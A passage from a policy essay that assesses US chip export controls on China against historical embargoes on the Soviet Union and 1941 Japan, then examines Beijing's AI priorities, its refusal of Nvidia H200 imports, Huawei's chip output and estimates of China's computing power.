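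The cases in which the Soviets did obtain Western technology are more informative. The Yerevan plant is one example. According to Merton, Xerox also sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them unused and 85 per cent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. The CIA's 1985 assessment lists nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, including rigid planning, secrecy between institutes and fear of what citizens might do with computers. Western export controls are not among them. Merton reports that a year later the agency considered controls only "possibly" a factor in the chip gap.

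Still, the embargo probably made some difference. In the same assessment, the CIA predicted that the Soviets could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, if they obtained complete factories or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in believing that the controls worked, but Philip Hanson also concluded that the embargo had "probably" delayed Soviet military progress, and Lind and Mastanduno consider his study of Soviet technology imports authoritative. Merton adds that Moscow lobbied hard against the controls, which would have been odd if they had done it no harm.

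The embargo probably added a few years to the Soviet lag in some technologies, but most of the lag probably came from the weaknesses of Soviet industry. Those weaknesses also limited the harm the embargo could do, because a factory that can't use a foreign machine properly loses little when a government withholds it. China's firms would make much better use of unrestricted imports, so the same ban could hurt China more at first than it hurt the Soviet Union. China's stronger industry should also help it replace the missing goods sooner. The Soviet record is therefore a poor basis for predicting that chip controls will have little effect, or that their effect will last for decades.

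Neither the embargo nor the lag ended Soviet military computing. The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, and that other users, including its East European allies, would bear the shortages. Soviet designers also compensated for unreliable parts by putting three computers in each intercontinental missile, so that the others could take over if one failed. Computers failed in some test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that had failed because of them.

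The CIA thought that the lack of fast computers had prevented, delayed or weakened Soviet systems such as missile defence and large command networks. Yet in 1987 the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* noted that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had singled out microelectronics and computers to help revive the economy and narrow the gap with the West. The embargo delayed Soviet programmes and made them more expensive, but there is no sign that it persuaded Moscow to limit them.

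### Japan loses its oil

The Soviet Union had plenty of oil and other raw materials, but Japan in 1941 was short of both. It produced only about a tenth of the oil it used and bought around 80 per cent from the United States, and it had been fighting a war in China since 1937.

President Franklin Roosevelt restricted exports to Japan gradually, starting with aviation fuel and the best scrap metal in July 1940. He held back from an oil embargo because he expected it to push Japan into seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. As late as 24 July 1941, he told visitors that cutting off the oil a year earlier would have meant war.

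In July 1941 Japan was moving troops into southern Indochina, a French colony within reach of the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed a licence to pay for American goods. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets. Roosevelt seems to have intended to allow some oil sales, but officials led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, released no money for them. Historians disagree about how much Roosevelt knew of this and when, but he did not reverse the policy.

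On 31 July 1941 Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that Japan's oil stocks would last two years, or 18 months if it went to war. By October he was complaining that the navy burned 400 tons an hour. By December Japan had roughly 43 million barrels in reserve. American shipbuilding made the deadline more pressing, because Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944.

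The United States wanted much more than a retreat from southern Indochina. In a note of 26 November, Secretary of State Cordell Hull called on Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and, in effect, abandon its alliance with Germany and Italy. In return, the United States would release Japan's assets and negotiate a new trade agreement. General Tojo Hideki, who became prime minister in October, had argued that leaving China would waste years of sacrifice and endanger Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea.

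Japan's leaders could accept the American terms, wait or fight. If they accepted, they would give up most of what they had been fighting for and still rely on the United States for oil. Washington could cut off that oil again, which made its promise worth less. This was Fearon's commitment problem. If they waited, they would run down their reserves while the American fleet grew. Tojo warned on 5 November that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. They chose war, although Nagano could not promise victory. The navy's war plans included the United States because the Philippines, then under American control, lay beside the route from the Dutch oilfields, and the navy did not expect Washington to stay neutral.

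On 20 November Japan proposed a smaller bargain, offering to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored oil supplies and stopped obstructing Japan's efforts to settle the war in China. Hull considered a three-month truce with limited oil sales, but dropped the idea within days. Nobody knows whether the truce would have held, but the offer shows that Japan was still willing to trade a recent gain for oil, even though it refused to give up China.

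### Did the embargo cause the attack or only its timing?

Some historians treat the embargo as the main reason Japan went to war with the United States when it did. In *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), Jeffrey Record argues that it left Japan to choose between war and a humiliating surrender of its position in Asia. The timing supports him. Before the freeze, Japan's leaders were still debating whether to attack the Soviet Union, which Germany had invaded in June. On 6 September, six weeks after the freeze, they agreed to prepare for war with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands by late October if diplomacy had failed.

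Others put more weight on Japan's existing plans and think it would have gone after the oil sooner or later. In January, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku proposed an attack on Pearl Harbor. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved an advance to the south, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Michael Barnhart, in *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987), traces the expansion to officers who concluded after the First World War that Japan couldn't win a long war while it depended on imports.

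In July Japan's leaders had accepted a risk of war but had not decided to start one, so the freeze probably did more than confirm a settled plan. It gave them a deadline, and the timing may have been decisive because Japan was counting on a German victory. The Soviet army began its counter-attack outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before Pearl Harbor (by American time), and by the following spring Japan's leaders might have been less confident that Germany would win. Even if the embargo only brought the decision forward, it could have led to a war that would not otherwise have happened.

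The political scientist Dale Copeland uses Japan as a leading case for his theory of how trade affects the risk of war. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that the effect depends on what a dependent state expects to happen to its trade. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to stay at peace, but one that expects to lose it may fight to secure supplies before it becomes weaker. This differs from the view of many liberals, who think trade prevents war because both sides would lose by fighting, and of many realists, who think it causes war because states fear depending on others.

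Suppose a state values continued trade at 100, a cut-off at minus 200, and going to war at minus 50 after counting the risks. Peace is the better choice as long as the chance of continued trade is above one half. If the state could replace most of the imports, so that it valued a cut-off at minus 40, it would prefer peace even if it were certain to lose the trade. These figures are invented, but they show why the same restriction could push one state towards war and not another.

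The theory helps explain why the Soviet Union did not go to war over CoCom. The Soviet Union produced its own oil, could still import Western grain under CoCom, and would have risked nuclear war by attacking Western Europe. But the Japanese case is harder to interpret than the theory suggests. Japan lost its oil supply because it was already expanding by force, so its aggression helped cause both the embargo and the war.

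### Would chip controls make war over Taiwan more likely?

In arguments about AI, Taiwan resembles the Dutch East Indies of 1941. TSMC's main factories are there, and China claims the island. In *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), Copeland extends his theory to American relations with China and warns that growing pessimism about trade could make conflict more likely. By that logic, Beijing might use force if it concluded that it would never again be able to buy the chips it needed.

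In 2022 Chen Wenling, a prominent economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a state-backed think tank, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She was speaking several months before the October chip controls, and about much broader sanctions. Her remark shows that the idea has circulated in Beijing, but it isn't evidence of government policy.

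The comparison with 1941 has two serious weaknesses. First, China makes chips at home, whereas Japan had almost no oil of its own. Lind and Mastanduno describe how China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, produced advanced chips with older printing machines after it lost access to the best ones, though its chips are worse and it wastes more of them. Second, computers don't use up chips the way ships use up fuel. Without new imports, China's AI developers could fall behind while its armed forces kept operating with the chips they had.

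Seizing the factories would also do China little good. Japanese engineers got damaged oilfields in the Dutch East Indies producing again within months, but a chip factory needs constant supplies of chemicals, spare parts and software support from several countries, most of which would stop helping after an invasion. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that military force would leave the plants unable to operate. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the plants itself if China invaded, so that Beijing could not hope to capture them.

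These objections answer the claim that China would invade Taiwan to get chips, but not an argument that the technology analyst Ben Thompson made in 2025. If Chinese companies can't buy from TSMC, China would lose less from a war that destroyed TSMC's factories, while the United States would still lose its main source of advanced chips. The controls would then weaken one of China's reasons to avoid war, even though China would gain nothing by capturing the factories.

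That effect is probably small while the controls stay narrow. China still imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of other chips a year, and an invasion would put those imports at risk, along with much of its other foreign trade. Beijing also claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, so its decision whether to invade will depend on many things besides access to TSMC. The danger would grow if Washington extended its restrictions to ordinary chips and other goods that China could not replace. That is more than a remote possibility, because Lind and Mastanduno find that embargoes tend to spread.

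## How vital does China's leadership consider AI, and did the controls raise the stakes?

Outsiders have to infer how much China's leaders care about AI, and how long the country could do without the best chips, from what Beijing plans, funds and gives up. Nobody can put a figure on either, as Admiral Nagano could for Japan's oil supply when he briefed Emperor Hirohito in July 1941. Sacrifices are the hardest of these signs to fake, and since 2025 Beijing has kept out many American chips that Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy.

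### What Beijing plans and pays for

On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he called AI a strategic technology, said that China had to master high-end chips to win superiority in it, and warned of unprecedented risks. The party published these remarks, so they may exaggerate its determination for foreign readers. How the Politburo spends its time is harder to fake. It holds a study session about every six weeks, and it had given only one earlier session to AI, in October 2018. China's leaders therefore took AI seriously four years before the chip controls, but they also had dozens of other subjects to consider.

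China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). Another contributor, Paul Triolo, points out that officials drafted the 2021 plan before both the main chip controls and the boom in generative AI. We therefore can't tell from the increase how much either one contributed.

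The plan's spending targets have changed less than its wording. In Euclera's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and several other technologies. But its target for growth in national research spending is more than 7 per cent a year, the same as in 2021 and below the 9.1 per cent growth of 2025. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* finds no explicit call for massive new chip subsidies in the plan or the documents released with it, though it expects more state support. Caixin Global's commentary *Why Beijing is playing it safe with AI* (2026) describes the central government's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued".

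China's main state chip fund, often called the Big Fund, dates from 2014 and buys stakes in chipmakers, designers and toolmakers. It raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion) in its first round, 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) in 2019 and 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in 2024. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside a similar order of funding, $39 billion, for incentives to build chip factories, on top of a tax credit. But China also supports chips through provincial funds, state banks and cheap electricity, so its total spending is larger than the fund's and hard to measure.

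Private spending is much more lopsided. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Private investors look for profit, and the Chinese figure leaves out most of what the state spends, so the twelvefold gap doesn't measure how vital each country considers AI.

### Three reasons to want AI

Beijing could regard AI as vital for several reasons, and chip controls affect each one differently. If it wants to be self-sufficient in chips, so that no foreign government can cut China off, the controls hurt by withholding chipmaking tools but help by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who have no other supplier. If it wants AI used widely in the economy and the armed forces, it needs many chips to run models, but they don't all have to be the best. If it is racing to build AI that outperforms people at most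 mental work, it needs the largest training clusters it can assemble, and a shortage of Nvidia's chips is a much more serious problem.

The 2026 plan strongly supports the first two goals. It calls for high-performance Chinese AI chips and for AI in factories, schools, hospitals and government offices. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises the army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and autonomous systems.

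The plan's only direct statement about the third goal is a promise to explore pathways towards general AI. In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, aisafetychina calls this wording deliberately cautious because it implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. The Chinese term for general AI is ambiguous. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan* notes that it has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and can mean AI that works across many areas.

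### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas argues for taking the race seriously. He expects China to pool its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match the leading American ones. National chip totals would then matter less than whether Beijing could concentrate enough chips in one place. He also expects China to hide its progress and publish modest targets to avoid alarming Washington.

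Harithas reaches these conclusions by imagining himself as a Chinese planner, so they are predictions, not evidence of what Beijing has decided. His point about concealment also makes the theory hard to disprove, because officials might say little about a race whether they were hiding one or not running one. William Hannas and colleagues at CSET used more direct evidence in a 2025 study of Wuhan, which they describe as a testing ground for AI that learns from its physical and social surroundings. They argue that China sees this as another route to general AI. If they are right, using AI widely is partly a way for China to compete in the race to general AI.

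Several analysts think Beijing puts wide use of AI first. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, notes that general AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which suggests a long-term interest without much urgency. She contrasts this with Silicon Valley, where leading companies describe the contest as a race to general AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing is prioritising practical applications over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expects planners to bet heavily on robots and other AI systems, and names self-reliance and wide use as the main themes.

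The plan's approach to computing power also suggests that Beijing is not in a hurry to build general AI. Beijing wants a national network that spreads work across data centres, and cheaper computing for small companies. A government in a hurry would reserve its best chips for one or two laboratories. The plan proposes only feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" clusters.

This evidence suggests that wide use and self-sufficiency are Beijing's main goals and that general AI is an option it wants to keep open. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he wants to create general AI. The leadership could change its mind quickly if it came to believe such systems were close and the United States would get them first. In the decision rule, that belief would raise both V, the value of success, and L, the loss from lacking the capability.

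### What Washington has at stake

Washington's official language is at least as strong as Beijing's. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chorzempa finds the two governments' plans strikingly similar, since both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development. They differ most over the role of the state. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China went further and recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

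Those statements are no better as evidence than Chinese ones, but together with the investment figures they give little reason to think that China cares more about AI as a whole than the United States does. American companies, at least, seem to care more about general AI than the Chinese government does.

The imbalance is in how much each side cares about the chips. China's leaders regard advanced chipmaking as essential to national security and to almost everything else in their industrial plans. For Washington, keeping a particular chip out of China is one aim among several, and it has to be weighed against Nvidia's sales. This is closer to the imbalance Mack described in Vietnam, where the stronger side could accept defeat but the weaker side felt that it could not.

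### Was the chip drive already under way?

Critics of the controls say they backfire by driving China to replace American chips. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, replies that China's drive began before them. Beijing created the Big Fund in 2014, made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 strategy the following year, and included them in its next two five-year plans. The foundation says US semiconductor controls only began to take shape after 2019.

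The controls did not create the goal, but they could have made Beijing pursue it harder. The Big Fund's third round, raised 19 months after the October 2022 rules, was 69 per cent larger than the second. But the second was 47 per cent larger than the first, and it followed American restrictions on the telecoms firms ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019. The fund had only one round before those restrictions, so nobody can say how fast it would have grown without them.

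Triolo sees a clearer change in the official documents. He says the 2021 plan treated chips as part of ordinary modernisation, whereas the new one is about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies under outside pressure. Kendra Schaefer, who wrote Trivium's analysis, thinks the controls have also pushed Beijing to waste less of the computing power it has. A state-backed think tank puts Chinese organisations' rate of cloud use at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States, because many state-owned companies and government agencies still run their own data centres. Schaefer argues that these small, scattered sites compete for the same scarce AI chips and allocate them less efficiently than the large cloud companies do. The plan therefore encourages public cloud services.

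Some of China's response may be an imitation of other governments' subsidies rather than a reaction to export controls. Schaefer quotes an article in the Central Party School's journal that explains what officials mean by "extraordinary measures", another translation of the plan's phrase. The article cites American and European subsidies as examples of governments using unconventional means to compete.

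### Why Chinese firms started buying Chinese

The stronger argument that the controls backfired is about their effect on companies. For years, state plans had called for Chinese firms to buy domestic chips, but Nvidia's were better and came with software that engineers already knew. The controls added a risk that supplies would stop. Suppose a company earns 100 from a system built on American chips, 70 from one built on Chinese chips, and only 10 if it chooses American chips and loses its supply partway through. It will buy American as long as it puts the chance of a cut-off below one in three. Few managers would have put the chance near that level before 2019, but some reasonably might after several bans and reversals.

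In a 2024 study of supply chains, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that after the United States restricted exports to a Chinese customer, that customer's American suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, including ones the rules did not cover. A Chinese company could therefore lose a supplier without being listed, which gave it a reason to look for replacements early.

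*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, uses patents from both countries to measure how far apart American and Chinese technology had grown in each field. Where the two moved apart, Chinese firms produced more patents but were less productive and less valuable. This fits the idea that separation makes firms invent substitutes but hurts their performance. The data cover only the first two decades of the century, so they can't show the effect of the 2022 controls, and patent counts are weak evidence of whether a new chip is any good.

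The effects of the controls are also hard to separate from those of China's own incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, also writing for DigiChina, describes a proposed 20 per cent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts, so a Chinese product priced at 100 would compete as if it cost 80. Some data centres that use Chinese AI processors have reportedly had their power costs cut by up to half. Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of its own AI chips, and the developer Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's Ascend processors, which helped it compete for public contracts. Sun attributes both decisions to these incentives, although a shortage of Nvidia chips would have encouraged them too.

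### The chips that Beijing kept out

Events since 2025 are a rough test of what would happen if American chips became available again. Washington blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. Beijing discouraged purchases and effectively halted them around August 2025, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

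Under the terms reported in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), US officials would consider applications to ship H200 chips to China case by case from January 2026. Shipments could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, where they faced a 25 per cent tariff.

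Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. They would not have placed these orders if the controls had persuaded them to prefer Chinese chips. But in January Chinese customs told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. One person familiar with the instructions called them "basically a ban for now". Beijing's restrictions partly replaced American export controls in protecting Chinese chipmakers from their main competitor.

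A US official told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal". By then, Beijing was starting to relent. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) described a plan to let leading AI companies apply for the chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that each company had US permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

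Large-scale imports still did not follow. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The size of the stockpile is uncertain. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales to China of its Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter ending in October. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the sources may have overestimated the number. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

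### Why would Beijing refuse?

Beijing's desire to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers best explains the details of its H200 policy. In January officials considered making companies buy a certain proportion of Chinese chips along with their H200s, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026). In July they reportedly wanted companies to train models on H200s and run the finished models on Chinese processors. Chinese chips can already do much of the work of running models, so Beijing was letting in American chips mainly where its own were weakest. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training capacity while China still aimed for self-sufficiency.

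Security fears probably played some part. A plan reported in early January would have barred the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure from using the chips, but allowed commercial buyers to. That is a sensible precaution against a foreign supplier, but it doesn't explain why Beijing then restricted companies such as ByteDance too.

Beijing may also have wanted leverage. It imposed the January limits during trade negotiations and worded them vaguely, which led some observers cited in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) to think it was keeping its options open. But a government bargaining mainly for access would normally accept it once offered, and Beijing was still holding back most of the chips ten months later. It could have been waiting for an offer of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though no public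 demand for them accompanied the restrictions.

Beijing's refusal of H200s is better evidence of its commitment to self-sufficiency than any speech, because it was expensive. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing was prepared to let its AI companies pay that price to protect its chip industry. The refusal is also evidence against an all-out race to general AI, since a government in such a race would have taken every H200 it could get. But a government that expected the race to last for many years might still accept weaker models now in return for a secure chip supply later.

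China was looking for computing power elsewhere, so the unused chips aren't a sign that its government had accepted a limit on its AI programme. Buyers obtained some H200s through intermediaries, and CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington. Beijing was limiting its dependence on the United States while its companies kept expanding.

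In September 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies predicted that Beijing would not let Washington use access to American chips as leverage. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports that prediction and weakens the opposite theory of Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, that selling the chips would keep China dependent and discourage its chipmakers.

Beijing's refusal could mean that it placed a low value on access to the H200 (B in the decision rule) or that it did not trust the access to last (q). The episode doesn't show which, because the US offered an older chip in limited numbers and had already reversed itself over the H20. A company planning next year's model could still use such an offer, but it was worth much less to a leadership deciding whether to rely on American chips for the next ten years.

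## How far have the chip controls changed China's AI development?

Huawei's most powerful AI chip of 2026 does about half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in 2022. Yet the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months. A shortage of chipmaking tools limits the chips that Chinese factories can produce, which in turn limits developers' computing power, but Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage at each stage. The controls' effect is therefore clearest in chipmaking and hardest to measure in the models.

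### What Chinese factories can make

The densest chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which ASML can't sell to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead. When a pattern is too fine for one exposure, it splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of each other. CSIS notes that SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, well beyond what experts had thought possible. The extra exposures slow production and raise costs.

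According to the research institute Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's twofold advantage to last until at least 2030, because SMIC's next process is only about 20 per cent denser and China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then. That forecast could be too pessimistic about China, as CSIS reported that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aiming for volume production in 2027.

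SMIC doesn't publish its yield, meaning the share of chips on each wafer that work, but Huawei's designs give a clue. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, uses two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and TSMC reportedly made many of them. The Ascend 950 of 2026 depends much more on SMIC, and its two pieces measure only about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to lose fewer to defects. If defects land at random, the share of pieces without one is

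$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the piece. With an invented D of 0.2, about 26 per cent of the larger pieces would work, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei would get more working silicon from each wafer but have less of it in each chip.

### How many AI chips can Huawei produce?

High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's factories do. This memory is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, Chinese firms bought more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its median estimate of Huawei's output for that year depends on four sources of memory.

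| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign memory, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

This total is nearly double the 800,000 that the institute estimates for 2025. US officials had estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 that year, so outside estimates can be badly wrong. Huawei's stockpile of processors from TSMC may explain part of the difference.

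Nvidia will sell about four times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and each Nvidia chip is far more powerful. Epoch AI compares the two companies in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. On this measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output will be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or about 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. These figures do not show the gap between China and the United States, because Nvidia sells worldwide and several other Chinese firms design AI chips.

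Nvidia's B300 can do nearly seven times as many low-precision calculations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips together. It already sells a system of 384 chips and plans one of 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. In the planned system, however, data travelling between distant chips shares connections that may be congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this matters. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so the real gap in performance is probably wider than the gap in specifications.

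Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. Its first chip with roughly the performance of Nvidia's B200 is due in late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. With optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The controls may therefore preserve an American lead for years without capping China's computing power.

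The controls clearly caused much of Huawei's difficulty. Until American rules stopped it in 2020, TSMC made Huawei's most advanced chips on the same production lines it used for Apple's. Without the controls, Huawei might still have designed worse AI chips than Nvidia, but it would not have had to make them with SMIC's older technology.

### How much computing power does China have?

Chinese developers can also buy, smuggle or rent American chips, so they have much more computing power than Huawei's output alone would give them. Estimates of the total vary widely. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026, gives two. The first is a count of chips from every known source, including rented ones, and comes to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. For the second, another analyst, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much compute China would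 need to train and run its models, and got 2.8 million. He relied on a good deal of guesswork and thought both estimates might be wrong, so the close match is only limited evidence that they are accurate.

Later in the year, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. All of Huawei's 2026 output would account for less than half of the increase since April, so the two teams probably also counted differently.

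A Chinese industry forecast is closer to the April figures. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, and an H100 performs about a thousandth of that on 16-bit numbers. The forecast equals about 2.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, but only half as many if it refers to 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

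The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1. Counting chips makes the gap look much smaller. CSIS projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but China's total consisted largely of weaker chips.

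National totals also matter less if Beijing can concentrate its chips in one place, as Harithas argues. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of what a company can build with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its cost at $6.4 billion and its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, but more than enough to train models that would have led the field a few years ago.

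### The scale of smuggling and rented computing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute at the time. The H20s that China legally imported before Washington banned them in April 2025 provided about 220,000 H100-equivalents, although Chinese firms had spent almost $18 billion on them.

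The estimate combines two approaches. One starts from indictments and news reports of missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each sells, giving a median of about 700,000. Both draw partly on the same reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators miss. The institute assumes they detected between 10 and 80 per cent of it.

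China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could plausibly explain much of the difference, though customs agencies also record ordinary trade inconsistently.

Chinese companies have also rented large amounts of American computing power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that, as of November 2026, such remote access provides about a fifth of China's compute and about a third (1.2 million H100-equivalents) of its compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all Chinese compute.

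The Institute for Progress expects remote access to reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The totals that ServerNews gives from the institute's study imply similar shares of 22 per cent in 2026 (1 million out of 4.6 million) and 32 per cent in 2027 (2.8 million out of 8.8 million). The institute made these projections before the November 2026 rule that requires licences for much of this trade.

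China's best-known laboratories also seem to have used smuggled or rented chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group showed signs of having been made using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. His analysis is indirect and was published in a social media post, so it needs confirmation.

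### How far behind are Chinese models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months. This figure is an imperfect measure of China's lag. People often treat it as one because most Chinese laboratories publish their weights, as Luong explains in *Two Loops* (2026), but American companies release open models too, and some Chinese models are closed. If an American company released the best open model, the gap would shrink without any Chinese progress. A company may also hold back an open model for commercial reasons, which would lengthen the gap even if its technology were up to date.

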